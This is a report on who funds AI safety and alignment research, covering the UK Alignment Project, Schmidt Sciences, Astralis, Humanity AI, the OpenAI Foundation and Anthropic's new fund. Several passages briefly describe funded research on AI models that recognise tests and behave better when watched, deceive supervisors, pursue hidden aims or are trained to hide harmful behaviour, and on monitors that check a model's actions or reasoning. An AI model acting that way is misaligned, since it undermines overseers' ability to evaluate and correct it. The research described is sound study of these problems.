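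Only three of the sixteen contributions are public. OpenAI gave $7.5 million (£5.6 million), about a fifth of the total. AWS offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits, and Canada promised C$1 million, a little over £500,000. Together these come to about £11 million, which is 41% of the £27 million fund if that total includes the credits, which is unclear.

Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much British taxpayers are paying, whether the four companies together supply more than half of the money, or how much of the money is new to the field. Manifund's table already lists Schmidt Sciences and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, and its figures for them may include what they gave to the Alignment Project.

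### The research agenda

The fund supports work on two questions set out in the UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas*. One is how to stop an AI system from doing something dangerous even when it tries to. For example, a developer might have a second model check each action before the first can carry it out. The other is how to build systems that do not attempt dangerous actions, which probably requires changing how developers train them.

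The institute arranged its more detailed questions by academic discipline so that a cryptographer or an economist could find a suitable problem without first learning AI safety jargon. *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* explains that the institute deliberately chose areas it thinks AI safety researchers underrate. Supporters of a broader funding base hope new funders will make this kind of choice.

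The institute's interests still influence the agenda. *The Alignment Project by UK AISI* acknowledges that many alignment questions concern scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves) because the institute's teams and their collaborators had worked on it most. One of the fund's seven advisers, Buck Shlegeris, runs Redwood Research, which is among Coefficient's largest grantees. The fund depends less on the field's established circles than Coefficient does, but it still has ties to them.

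### From call to award

Applicants had six weeks to submit a proposal of up to 500 words on the problem, 500 on the expected results and timetable, and 200 on the budget. Members of the institute's research staff, called Research Sponsors, assessed the proposals. Each proposal had to be relevant, feasible, original and useful, and come from a team that could carry it out.

The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The institute shortlisted 101, and each team spent three or four weeks improving its proposal with a Research Sponsor. A panel that excluded the sponsors then assessed the full proposals, and a selection board made the final decisions. Sixty projects in eight countries won grants. This is at most one in thirteen applications,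 compared with about one in eight for the European Research Council's Starting Grants.

The institute announced the awards in February 2026, five months after the deadline and three months after it had planned to notify applicants. This was still faster than Horizon Europe.

Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. If the whole £27 million went to the 60 projects, they received £450,000 each on average. At that average, the 41 shortlisted proposals that missed out would have cost about £18 million more. Some were no doubt weak, but a new funder could start with this list and save months of searching. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* similarly describes the company's contribution as money for more of the projects that experts had already vetted.

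The fund's terms suit universities better than small non-profits. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) recommends projects of 6 to 24 months and says the fund will cover all eligible costs, including salaries. But the fund normally pays monthly in arrears, after the grantee has reported on its progress. A team with £480,000 for a year would have to spend about £40,000 of its own money before the first payment. A university can easily do that, but a new laboratory might need a loan or another donor. The agreement also ends if the lead researcher moves to another university.

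For-profit companies can apply too, but they may receive venture capital instead of a grant. In that case, the investor gets a share of the company and expects it to make money eventually.

### Three of the projects

LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is using its grant to develop a system called Scientist AI. The system records where information on the web came from and how far to trust it, which should help a model separate facts from opinions. One component proposes explanations and another checks them. The two exchange messages in ordinary language so that people can follow the argument, but this is little help if the messages don't contain the reasoning that led to the system's conclusion. LawZero also trains the checker to have as little drive to pursue goals as possible, which should make it less likely to deceive anyone.

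A team at the ELLIS Institute (2026) in Tübingen, Germany, is studying whether models can detect that someone is testing them. The grant pays five researchers to work on this full time for two years. Because models may behave better when they recognise a test, progress here would make nearly every other safety test more informative, including those that governments might one day require by law.

Bei Jiang, a statistician at the University of Alberta, is working on failures too rare for ordinary testing to find. If a model does something dangerous once in a million conversations, a tester who tries 10,000 conversations has only about a 1% chance of seeing it, but a company whose users have 100 million conversations a day would face about 100 such failures daily. Running 10,000 tests without a failure shows, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. Engineers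 in other fields deal with this by testing mostly the conditions in which failure is likely, then correcting for how seldom those conditions occur. The same approach could work for AI models, although it may miss failures nobody has thought to look for.

Many of the other grantees come from outside AI safety. For instance, the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT study how rules and incentives affect people's behaviour, and will apply the same theory to AI systems. Established AI safety funders might not have thought to approach them.

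### How Canada and Australia joined

Canada's C$1 million came from its AI safety institute (Government of Canada, 2025). It passed through CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation that governments and private donors support, and is only for Canadian research. Four projects, including Jiang's, will receive C$165,000 each for one year, with a possible second year (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). The first year costs C$660,000, which leaves enough for about half of the second.

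This arrangement keeps Canadian taxpayers' money in Canada, which avoids one of the disputes that the Venice proposal left unresolved. Canada shares the research agenda, the call for proposals and the expert reviewers with the other backers. Research councils in other countries could join on the same terms without first hiring alignment specialists, which is important because the field has so few grantmakers. Norway's research council could join without drawing on the country's oil fund.

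Canada's C$1 million contribution is a small part of what it spends on AI safety. CIFAR's *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute* (2024) describes a C$27 million research programme that CIFAR runs for the institute. The contribution is equal to less than 4% of that amount. The programme had supported sixteen projects by February 2026.

Australia's AI Safety Institute joined the Alignment Project in February 2026 but has not published the size of its contribution. AAP's *AI on a budget* reports that the institute has a much smaller budget than similar bodies abroad, so the contribution is unlikely to be large. Like Singapore's institute, it mainly tests models and advises regulators. Adding to another country's fund may be the cheapest way for an institute with little money to support alignment research.

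The British institute is unusual in having over 100 technical staff, some of them from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They can judge interpretability proposals themselves, whereas most finance ministries would have to ask someone else.

### Companies that pay for research on their own products

OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are helping to fund research that could show that their own models are dangerous. Researchers have more protection than they would with a direct grant from one of these companies, because a government institute runs the selection and no company can close the fund by withdrawing. The institute also considers conflicts of interest from the first assessment onwards.

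These safeguards have a gap, because the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allows each funder to review applications and score them by its own criteria. OpenAI says its money did not influence selection. That could be true even under these rules, since OpenAI joined late and may never have scored anything. But Anthropic and AWS joined before applications opened, and nothing in the guidance would have stopped them from marking down a project they disliked. The institute could remove the doubt by barring companies from scoring, or by publishing which funders scored which proposals.

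The rules on publication are also weak. The UK AI Security Institute said it would decide on any restrictions case by case, and told applicants to check a funder's requirements before releasing results. Sponsors in other industries have sometimes delayed or suppressed unwelcome findings. Norway's oil fund, by contrast, requires the results of its much smaller research grants to be freely available. A few alignment results might be dangerous to publish, but the institute could judge that without consulting the companies.

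Grantees own what they invent, and the project receives a free worldwide licence that it can pass on to others. The licence could help good safety methods spread quickly. It might also give the companies that back the fund free use of those methods, though they would probably have that anyway if the researchers published them.

Two advisers have ties the public should know about. Bengio founded LawZero, which won a grant. Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University was on OpenAI's board when the project began, as Transformer noted. The advisers guide the fund's research direction, while the panel and the selection board judge proposals, so Bengio may have had no say in LawZero's grant. Applicants could check this if the institute named the selection board's members and published who withdrew from each decision.

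METR and other outside evaluators would need to know whose money they were getting. The fund can apparently tie a grant to a particular funder, because Canada's contribution goes only to Canadian projects and the ELLIS Institute names the UK's technology department as its funder. The fund could therefore offer evaluators grants funded entirely with public money. Until it does, they may have to refuse its money for the same reason that METR refuses the OpenAI Foundation's.

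### A government's changing priorities

In February 2025 the British government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Critics saw a shift towards national security and away from the wider harms of AI. The institute's best answer to them is the Alignment Project, which it launched five months later. At the launch Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said that alignment had been at the heart of the institute's work "since day one". The fund's two research questions are about dangerous actions by AI systems, so they fall under both safety and security.

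Ministers also justified the project by arguing that people and businesses will use AI more if they trust it, and that this will create jobs and improve public services. This argument may win over a finance ministry that has no interest in the risks of superhuman AI. As in the EU, it could also direct funding towards the reliability of today's products, though there is little sign of that so far among the 60 projects.

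The lack of a second funding round is more worrying than the new name. In February 2026 the UK Government promised to open one that summer, in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. By August, the UK AI Security Institute was telling researchers on its page *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, without giving a reason. The institute still expected to offer other academic grants, but its earlier ones were much smaller. Its Challenge Fund, for work on subjects such as cyberattacks and misuse, gives at most £200,000 per project. Its twenty grants for research on AI's risks to society totalled about £4 million, according to *UK AI Security Institute Awards £4M Across 20 Systemic Safety Projects* (Cummings, 2026).

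The institute has also lost Geoffrey Irving, who was its chief scientist when the project launched and the person most closely associated with it. He now leads Resolution, whose grant from Coefficient is more than four times the size of the whole Alignment Project. There is no evidence that his departure caused the delay, but a government that pays civil service salaries will find it hard to keep people like him when philanthropists want them too.

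Most new British funding for AI is going to security. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* reports that an October 2026 plan allocated £415 million of its £621 million in itemised funding to four security programmes. One new centre for finding software vulnerabilities gets £70 million, more than two and a half times the Alignment Project's total. Ministers did not necessarily take this money from alignment, and better defences against hackers are useful. But a research group whose two-year grant ends in 2028 cannot assume the fund will still exist to renew it.

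### ARIA and AI Forge

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds ambitious and risky research, backs the Alignment Project and runs its own programmes. ARIA's *Funded projects* says the teams in one of them, Safeguarded AI, include specialists in formal verification, the mathematical proof that a system meets a precise specification. Unlike testing, a proof can cover every possible input. But the proof guarantees only what the specification contains, and nobody yet knows how to express "do no serious harm" mathematically.

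ARIA also joined Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences and two other funders in a 2026 call for research on the safety of many AI agents working together, according to Manifund. The funders offered a total of up to $10 million, in grants of up to $1 million. Here too, a public agency shares a programme with a company whose products the researchers may study.

In the United States, DARPA and the National Science Foundation run AI Forge, which supports university research on AI interpretability, control and robustness. Each award is worth about $1.5 million over one year. That is slightly more than the Alignment Project's usual maximum, but many of the Project's grants last much longer. A professor who already has a team could do a great deal with an AI Forge award, but one who had to recruit first might spend half the year hiring and could offer new staff only a few months of secure work.

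AI Forge's second call, which closed to initial proposals in November 2026, was open only to American universities, so independent laboratories such as Redwood and FAR.AI could not apply on their own. The Alignment Project accepts universities, non-profits and companies from any country. But as far as its published description shows, AI Forge takes no money from AI companies, so its grantees avoid one conflict of interest. They may face another if they study military uses of AI, because DARPA is part of the Defense Department.

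### Nvidia's gift of computing

On 13 October 2026 Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for advanced AI, committed computing power to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. It valued the contribution at $250 million over five years. If that valuation is right, each year's $50 million share would be worth more than the entire Alignment Project.

Computing is worth less to a laboratory than cash of the same value, because it cannot pay salaries. Suppose each researcher used $250,000 of computing a year and cost $150,000 to employ. It would then take 200 researchers to use up Nvidia's gift, and another funder would have to spend $30 million a year to employ them. Theoretical work such as Bergemann and Morris's needs very little computing, so it would hardly benefit.

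The gift may also cost Nvidia much less than $250 million. If the company values an hour on one chip at $3 but can provide it for $1, the gift costs it about $83 million. At $3 an hour, $250 million would keep roughly 1,900 chips running continuously for five years. Prices are likely to fall over that time, so it matters whether Nvidia has promised a fixed number of hours or a fixed dollar value at prevailing prices. If the price halved, a fixed dollar value would buy a laboratory twice as many hours.

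For some research, though, independent groups lack computing power most of all. A team might want to train several large models with hidden flaws and test whether interpretability methods can find the flaws. Few universities could afford that, and a cash grant of £450,000 would cover little of the cost.

Gifts in kind also give the donor a different sort of influence. A company cannot easily get back cash it has paid out, but it can stop providing computing that it supplies month by month. The Alignment Project sometimes offers credits for using companies' models over the internet, and a company that provides this access can withdraw it or see what researchers ask its models. Nvidia's commercial interests might make it reluctant to support research on tracking chips after sale, which could help governments enforce export controls on its products.

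The Alignment Project addresses some of these problems by giving each grantee both cash for staff and computing credits for experiments. It can combine Amazon's computing with other backers' money, so a laboratory does not need a second donor before it can use the first one's gift.

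## Technology philanthropists outside effective altruism

A technology founder can fund AI safety research without parliamentary approval or a change to a fund's mandate. Apart from Moskovitz, Tallinn and others close to effective altruism, few have done so. Other donors have announced several large sums since 2025, but most of that money either has not yet been paid or is meant for other work on AI.

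| Donor or group | Announced | Grants made public by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m in 2025, then three calls in 2026 | $10m to 27 projects; 21 more with no published total |
| Astralis Foundation | About $100m in 2026 | More than $30m in its first 18 months |
| Jan Beckers | €50m over three to seven years | No total published |
| Navigation Fund | $20m a year | Apparently never went ahead |
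| Humanity AI | $500m over five years | $8m from its pooled fund |

### Schmidt Sciences

Schmidt Sciences, Eric and Wendy Schmidt's foundation, supports research on AI, astrophysics, biology, climate and space. *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025) announced the foundation's first 27 AI safety projects, which develop ways to test large language models. Grants averaged about $370,000 per project. The Center for AI Safety provided computing, and OpenAI gave the researchers access to its models.

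The grantees include Yoshua Bengio and Zico Kolter, who were already prominent in AI safety, and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, who co-wrote *AI Snake Oil*, a sceptical book about what AI can do. The funder is thus drawing on a wider range of opinion than the field's founders did.

A further 21 projects study the extra computation that a model does when it reasons through a problem before answering. One examines whether monitoring a model's written reasoning improves safety, and another whether models behave differently when someone is watching. University announcements date these awards to early 2026, according to Manifund, but Schmidt Sciences has not published their total value. If these awards matched the average for the earlier projects, they would total nearly $8 million.

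Schmidt Sciences ran three calls for proposals in 2026, on trustworthy AI, interpretability, and the safety of many AI agents working together. All had closed by August. It planned to decide on the first two in the summer and the third in the autumn, but by 1 November it had announced no awards from any of them.

Michael Belinsky, who led the safety programme at Schmidt Sciences, left for the OpenAI Foundation in July, and Schmidt Sciences had not named a successor by November. The organisation has not said whether his departure caused the delay. Manifund estimates that only two of the eleven staff listed under AI and computing work on safety, so losing one person could easily slow the programme.

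Schmidt Sciences ran the call on multiple agents with Google DeepMind and ARIA. The other two funders were the Cooperative AI Foundation and Google's charity, Google.org. Nobody has published how much of the $10 million maximum would come from Schmidt Sciences.

### How it chooses, and why it prefers academics

In its call on trustworthy AI, Schmidt Sciences offered grants of up to $1 million and others of $1 million to $5 million or more, all for one to three years. It was most interested in the larger, more ambitious projects. Manifund expects Schmidt Sciences to give $20 million to AI safety in 2026, which would cover only four grants of $5 million. Schmidt Sciences will therefore have to fund very few large projects or spend more than Manifund's estimate.

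Universities, national laboratories and non-profit research organisations anywhere in the world could apply to Schmidt Sciences. They could also ask for computing, credits for using companies' models and help from software engineers. The main drawback is a 10% limit on overheads such as rent and administration. On $1 million of direct costs, a laboratory could claim $100,000 for overheads, compared with $250,000 at Horizon Europe's rate.

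Staff and outside reviewers judge the proposals together. They look for sound science, a suitable team and a plausible argument that success would reduce the risks of advanced AI. They often reject proposals for new tests when the applicant gives no good reason to trust the results. If a model appeared to lie in only 2% of staged conversations, for example, the applicant would have to explain why the test measures lying rather than confusion, and why a low score predicts honesty in real use.

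Applicants also have to say what researchers would learn if the project failed. This is a sensible way to fund work whose benefits nobody can measure directly, because reviewers can judge an experiment's design before they know whether the experiment makes AI safer.

Schmidt Sciences prefers to fund academics because of the incentives AI companies face. Its *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* notes that the leading companies do most of the safety research on the largest models, but have less reason to pay for basic research whose benefits arrive late or go to everyone, including their competitors. Schmidt Sciences regards that research as a public good and thinks academics could do much more of it.

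Funding universities is also practical because they already employ researchers and check how they spend their grants, so a foundation with two safety specialists can rely on them for much of the administration. But universities can be slow to hire, and an academic programme does little for groups that advise governments or test unreleased models under contract.

### Safety's share of Schmidt's AI giving

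AI safety is a small part of the AI work that the Schmidts' foundation funds. In November 2025 Schmidt Sciences (2025) announced more than $18 million over three years for 28 fellows in its AI2050 programme, nearly twice what it had given to its first 27 safety projects. AI2050 supports research meant to help AI bring great benefits by 2050. Some fellows are building AI systems that do science, and others are improving AI's use in biology and medicine.

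A few AI2050 fellows work on safety, so Schmidt Sciences' total safety funding is more than its $10 million programme. *Adam Gleave Named Schmidt Sciences AI2050 Early Career Fellow* describes a project at FAR.AI in which one team will train models to hide harmful behaviour while another develops tools to find and remove it. Other fellowships may help make AI more capable. According to Manifund, the foundation's wider AI work leans towards beneficial uses and faster progress.

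### Advisers from the existing funders

Schmidt Sciences has its own money and staff, but it takes advice from people at the field's established funders. Manifund lists five members of the safety programme's advisory board, including JueYan Zhang, who runs the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund; Ajeya Cotra, who worked at Open Philanthropy; and Yonadav Shavit, who has worked at OpenAI. Granted AI, a grants directory, has an older copy of the board's details that gives these affiliations by job title, and some may have changed since.

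Schmidt Sciences also advertised its 2026 call on LessWrong, where many people in the field would see it. Zhang and Cotra know which projects other funders have supported or rejected, and can warn a small team about weak proposals.

The drawback is that their opinions may lead Schmidt Sciences to make more of the same mistakes as everyone else. Suppose Coefficient and Schmidt Sciences each wrongly rejected 40% of good projects. Both funders would reject the same 16% of good projects if they judged independently, and the same 40% if they always agreed. The true figure is probably in between, and closer to 16% for academic projects, which outside reviewers also assess.

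### Who paid for LawZero

Bengio is one of the world's best-known computer scientists, so his fundraising is a good test of whether a famous scientist can attract new donors. He launched LawZero in June 2025 with roughly $30 million, according to Axios' *AI pioneer Bengio launches $30M nonprofit to rethink safety* (2025). He wanted to stop modelling intelligent machines on people, because systems that act like people might put their own interests first.

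The Decoder named five of its backers, including Tallinn, Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that has worked on AI risk for about a decade. Another was the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which manages charitable accounts for many donors, so naming it doesn't identify who gave the money.

That leaves Schmidt Sciences as the only clear outsider. It was already funding Bengio's research, and one of its first 27 projects was described as a step towards a "Cautious Scientist AI", the kind of system LawZero is now developing. A modest academic grant may therefore have helped lead to a gift to a new organisation. But even Bengio relied on several of the usual funders, and a less famous researcher would probably have much more trouble reaching new donors.

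### Jan Beckers

Jan Beckers founded BIT Capital, a German investment firm, and in 2023 set up the Global Technology Risk Foundation in Berlin with his sister Lisa. In September 2026 he committed €50 million to reducing the risks of advanced AI, according to GTR Foundation's *German Tech Investor Jan Beckers Commits €50 Million to Reduce Risks* (2026). He can spread the money over three to seven years, so he could give more slowly if technology shares fell. That flexibility makes planning harder for a laboratory.

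The foundation's new fund supports people and young organisations in any country who work on subjects including loss of control over AI, cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, and ways to verify international agreements. These are familiar concerns in AI safety, and past grantees include Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Beckers is therefore adding money and another decision-maker more than new priorities.

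Applicants send a proposal of one to three pages. The foundation aims to respond within 21 days, while the Alignment Project took about five months to announce its awards. Speed matters most to people about to leave a job or start an organisation, and university grants would rarely help them. The foundation does not publish its grant sizes or yearly spending, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the €50 million has reached grantees.

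Lisa Beckers, who manages the foundation, asked other funders to join and said the field needed "more independent capital". Her commitment would be small compared with some others from European technology money. The Norrsken Foundation, started by Niklas Adalberth, a founder of the payments company Klarna, committed €300 million to start-ups that use AI for good, according to Reuters' *Swedish investor Norrsken earmarks $348 million for 'AI for good'* (2025). Norrsken will invest in areas such as climate, health and education and, unlike Beckers, can hope to recover its money with a profit.

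### Astralis and the money it refuses

The Astralis Foundation consists of a British non-profit and a Swedish sister foundation. It says it has a dozen or more donors, none of them dominant. If fifteen donors gave equal amounts, losing one would reduce its income by less than 7%. Few other AI safety funders are as well protected against losing a single donor.

Astralis refuses money from major AI companies and their employees, from governments, and from political parties active in AI policy. An organisation like METR, which cannot accept the OpenAI Foundation's money, should find an Astralis grant much easier to accept. It would still want to know whether any donors own large stakes in AI companies, since an investor can have as strong a financial interest as an employee. The rule also prevents Astralis from raising money from AI companies' staff, whose wealth is growing fast.

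Astralis's grants concentrate on policy and on building the field in Europe and Asia, including China. Recipients include the Singapore AI Safety Hub and the European team of the Institute for Law & AI. Astralis is also considering work on overseeing AI companies. Little of this is laboratory research, so it would be a mistake to count its whole budget as money for alignment or interpretability.

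Astralis raised and spent more than $30 million on over fifteen grantees in its first 18 months, an average of roughly $2 million each. In an August 2026 job advertisement, it said it had "mobilized" more than $60 million that year and planned to reach about $100 million. The "mobilized" figure could include unpaid pledges. Astralis does not publish totals on its website, and it does not accept unsolicited applications.

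### The Navigation Fund's missing programme

Jed McCaleb, who made his fortune in cryptocurrency, finances the Navigation Fund. The fund once announced that it would give $20 million a year to AI safety, twice what Schmidt Sciences gave in 2025. Manifund found that the programme seemed never to have started and had disappeared from the fund's website. The fund gave no public explanation. McCaleb still supports some work in the field through Astera, another organisation he founded, which mainly backs the interpretability group Simplex.

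A researcher who planned around the Navigation Fund's announcement could have made a serious mistake. Laboratories would be wise to wait for a signed grant agreement before hiring, and anyone adding up funding totals would be wise to list announcements separately.

### Humanity AI and a different idea of harm

The largest sum in the table comes from established American foundations, some of them funded by technology fortunes. The MacArthur Foundation announced in 2025 that ten foundations would spend $500 million over five years through a coalition called Humanity AI. Members include the Ford, Mellon, Packard and Mozilla foundations and the Omidyar Network, part of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar's philanthropy. They want people to have a say in the future of AI, and they work on democracy, education, labour, the arts and security.

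According to Omidyar Network, part of Humanity AI's money goes into a shared fund managed by Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors. The fund made its first awards in May 2026. The amount announced in Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026) includes $8 million for the first grantees and $10 million for an open call that had not yet begun. The $8 million is less than 2% of the promised total, though the foundations also coordinate their separate grants.

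Causeartist reported that nine organisations received $500,000 each. They include the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of AI companies; the Center for Democracy and Technology; and the Pulitzer Center, which supports journalism. These three do different work from alignment and interpretability laboratories.

Humanity AI's funders and AI safety researchers focus on different risks. If a government used an AI system to decide welfare claims, Humanity AI's grantees might ask whether the system wrongly refuses poor applicants, whether clerks would lose their jobs and whether claimants could appeal. An AI safety researcher might ask whether the model could deceive its supervisors or pursue an aim that nobody gave it.

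A perfectly obedient system could still treat claimants unfairly if officials told it to save as much money as possible, and a fair appeals process would not reveal a model's hidden aims. The $500 million therefore cannot replace lost grants for alignment research, even if all of it is well spent.

Both groups can support independent testing, protection for whistleblowers and limits on AI companies' power. If Humanity AI reserved 5% of its money for independent evaluation, it would provide $5 million a year, about half of what Schmidt Sciences gave to AI safety in 2025. It would probably rather pay for tests of how models treat workers or children than for research on superhuman systems.

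Other coalitions have made similar choices. The European AI & Society Fund's *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI* describes grantees working to counter discrimination and biometric surveillance and to protect children from harmful chatbots. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that the Gates Foundation and Ballmer Group are among the funders of a 15-year, $1 billion plan to create AI tools for public defenders, social workers and others, an average of about $67 million a year. Omidyar's philanthropy also helped start Current AI, according to Fortune (2025).

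### What brings donors in

Donors' statements and choices suggest that philanthropists outside effective altruism usually start funding AI safety through someone they trust, or by joining a programme that is ready to take their money. Eric Schmidt wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* about the need for safety precautions, and his foundation then began by funding respected professors. Garrett Camp, a co-founder of Uber, gave €5 million to an established institution, the Institute of Science and Technology Austria, for trustworthy, human-centred AI (ISTA, 2026). It was his first gift to a European institute.

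Joining an existing fund is easier still, because somebody else has already hired staff and found projects. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation and the Packard Foundation both contributed to the AI Safety Fund, the AI companies' fund for outside safety research (Frontier Model Forum, *AI Safety Fund*). Packard is one of the few donors to have backed both this fund and Humanity AI. But the AI Safety Fund appears to be winding down, and Manifund found no new grantees in 2026. Packard's involvement in this kind of research may end with the fund unless it looks for another programme.

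Professional advisers can bring in donors who have never thought about AI risk. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, says six of its members helped create Global Shield, an advocacy organisation concerned with global catastrophes. A $550,000 grant allowed the team to launch it. Coefficient is also expanding its advisory work, and in October 2026 it appointed Joe Huston to oversee it. Its advice would bring in new money but leave its staff with much of the say over which projects to fund.

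### What keeps them away

Donors seldom explain why they have not funded something, so the evidence about their reasons is indirect. AI safety's association with effective altruism is one likely obstacle. In its report on LawZero, The Decoder linked many of the backers to the movement and mentioned critics who think effective altruism neglects present problems such as bias. A foundation that has worked on discrimination for years may not want to be named alongside those backers.

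Some donors support work on AI without joining effective altruism by joining a broader coalition. The businessman Frank McCourt, for example, is among the founders of the Pro-Human AI Coalition, as is Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. More than 50 organisations have joined the coalition, which wants AI to be "safe, democratized, and fair" and works on policy, public campaigns, markets and the design of AI systems. However, a coalition with so many aims may have little money for a difficult technical problem that its members rarely discuss.

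Results are also hard to judge. Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI* compares the development of advanced AI to alchemy, because researchers lack a scientific understanding of what makes these systems trustworthy. That is a good reason to fund the science, but it may put off donors who want to see results. The Gates Foundation can count how many public defenders use a new tool, while a donor to alignment research may wait years and still not know whether the work prevented any harm.

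Some of the richest people in technology are funding political campaigns against policies that many in AI safety support. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) describes a campaign group set up to discourage politicians from regulating AI. It began with more than $100 million, including money from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. That is ten times what Schmidt Sciences gave to safety research in 2025.

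By October 2026 the group had reported a quarter without new donations, and campaign groups on the safety side had become major funders. A donor who wants to avoid politics can still pay for technical research, but may worry about what grantees say in public. In October the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew support for a researcher whose public statements it found objectionable. A new donor without experienced staff would find such a dispute harder to handle, and could avoid most of the risk by giving to a university instead.

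## Money from OpenAI and Anthropic

The foundation that controls OpenAI holds shares for public purposes, as does a new fund at Anthropic. Anthropic's founders and many of its employees have also promised to give away much of their stock. On paper, these holdings and promises are worth more than $400 billion, over 200 times what the funders in Manifund's table expect to give to AI safety in 2026. Most of this wealth is still in shares, and the owners have promised very little of it specifically to safety research.

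### The OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion pledge

OpenAI began as a non-profit and later set up a company to raise money. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26% of the company and can appoint its board. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) puts the stake at about $130 billion, which implies that the whole company is worth $500 billion. At the $852 billion valuation from OpenAI's March 2026 funding round, 26% would be worth about $222 billion, although the new shares sold in that round may have reduced the Foundation's percentage.

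The OpenAI Foundation pledged $25 billion in October 2025 to health and to technical work on "AI resilience", according to *OpenAI基金会资助两百多个组织，具体都投了啥项目？* (理财随手记, 2026), an AI-written summary on a Chinese finance site. The pledge had no deadline and did not specify how the money would be split between the two areas.

The Foundation has so far spent little of its pledge. It gave away about $7.6 million in 2024 and $41 million in 2025, with nearly all of the 2025 money going to 208 American community organisations. By late September 2026, Manifund reports, it had approved more than $750 million in grant agreements and paid out nearly $200 million. It wants to reach $1 billion within a year, but it counts a grant towards that goal when it approves the agreement, which can be long before the grantee gets the money. Even at $1 billion a year, the pledge would take 25 years to fulfil.

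The AI resilience programme is the part relevant to safety researchers. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, runs it with a small team, and researchers have no way to apply. In June the Foundation was finalising $130 million in grants, about 0.5 per cent of the $25 billion, and some of that money will go to biosecurity and other subjects.

Manifund's estimate of $250 million for AI safety in 2026 therefore looks high. If half of the $130 million went to the safety of AI models and the Foundation added nothing before the end of the year, the Foundation's figure in the table would fall to $65 million, and Coefficient's share of the total would rise from 54% to 60%.

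### Grants without names

A 4 December post by 理财随手记 about the OpenAI Foundation's giving still named none of its AI resilience grants. The Foundation has been much quicker to publish details of its other grants. In September, *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced more than $125 million for scientific datasets and described some of the recipients. *Supporting Communities* (OpenAI Foundation, 2026) names all 163 non-profits that will share $50 million for local services, arts and journalism. The Rockefeller Foundation has announced a $50 million partnership with the OpenAI Foundation to help cities use AI in public services.

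There could be good reasons for the delay. Some of the AI resilience contracts may still be under negotiation, and a group that works on biological weapons might not want publicity. But until the names appear, outsiders can't tell whether the money is going to independent laboratories, to companies or to projects that have little to do with controlling advanced AI.

A board appointment and a job advertisement suggest that the Foundation does intend to fund such work. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who once worked at OpenAI, joined its board in September 2026, according to the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation has also advertised for a programme officer to work on the safety of AI models. An experienced specialist in that job could do a lot for a field with so few grantmakers, provided the Foundation didn't hire one from another funder, as it hired Michael Belinsky from Schmidt Sciences.

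### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic announced its own fund on 18 October 2026, a month before its shares began trading. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), it said it would commit 5% of its shares to the fund if stockholders approved. Eight days later, Anthropic reported in the registration document for its listing that it had already contributed 846,840,960 shares. The document did not mention a vote, according to Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026), so it is unclear whether stockholders voted.

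The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns. Anthropic chose this form over a charity so that the fund could give money in different ways. Because Anthropic owns the fund, the shares the fund holds do not count as outstanding in Anthropic's accounts, and other shareholders give up very little until the fund sells the shares or gives them away.

Anthropic's board decides what the fund distributes until it approves another arrangement. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) states that a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company, elects most of the directors. According to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), the trust elects four of the seven directors, and the founders control the vote for the other three. The trust may make the board more willing to use the fund generously. But the trustees do not choose grants, and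 the directors who do are also responsible for Anthropic's business.

The board may, but doesn't have to, add up to 2% more of the company to the fund each time the share price rises 50% above the last milestone, starting from the offer price of $83. The first milestone is therefore $124.50 and the second $186.75. The shares must close above the milestone on at least 90 of the previous 120 trading days. At the first milestone Anthropic would be worth around $2.25 trillion, and another 2% would add about $45 billion to the fund.

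Safety research is not among the fund's stated purposes. Anthropic says it keeps its research on AI safety and interpretability inside the company because that work has commercial as well as public value. Its examples of what the fund might do include large donations to traditional non-profits and direct payments to particular groups of people. Anthropic also discusses workers whose jobs AI disrupts, and it rules out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving.

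An independent laboratory is a non-profit, so the fund could support one under these terms. Anthropic's directors may think the company already does its share of safety research, but its work on its own models cannot replace outside research, especially research that checks the company's claims.

### What the fund could pay for

Anthropic's listing valued it at about $1.5 trillion, and 5% of that is $75 billion. If the fund spent 5% of its assets a year and gave a tenth of that spending to AI safety, researchers would receive $375 million a year. Only Coefficient has a larger amount in Manifund's table for 2026.

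| | At $1.5 trillion | After the share price halves |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a 5% stake | $75bn | $37.5bn |
| Yearly spending at 5% | $3.75bn | $1.875bn |
| A tenth of spending for AI safety | $375m | $187.5m |
| A hundredth of spending for AI safety | $37.5m | $18.75m |

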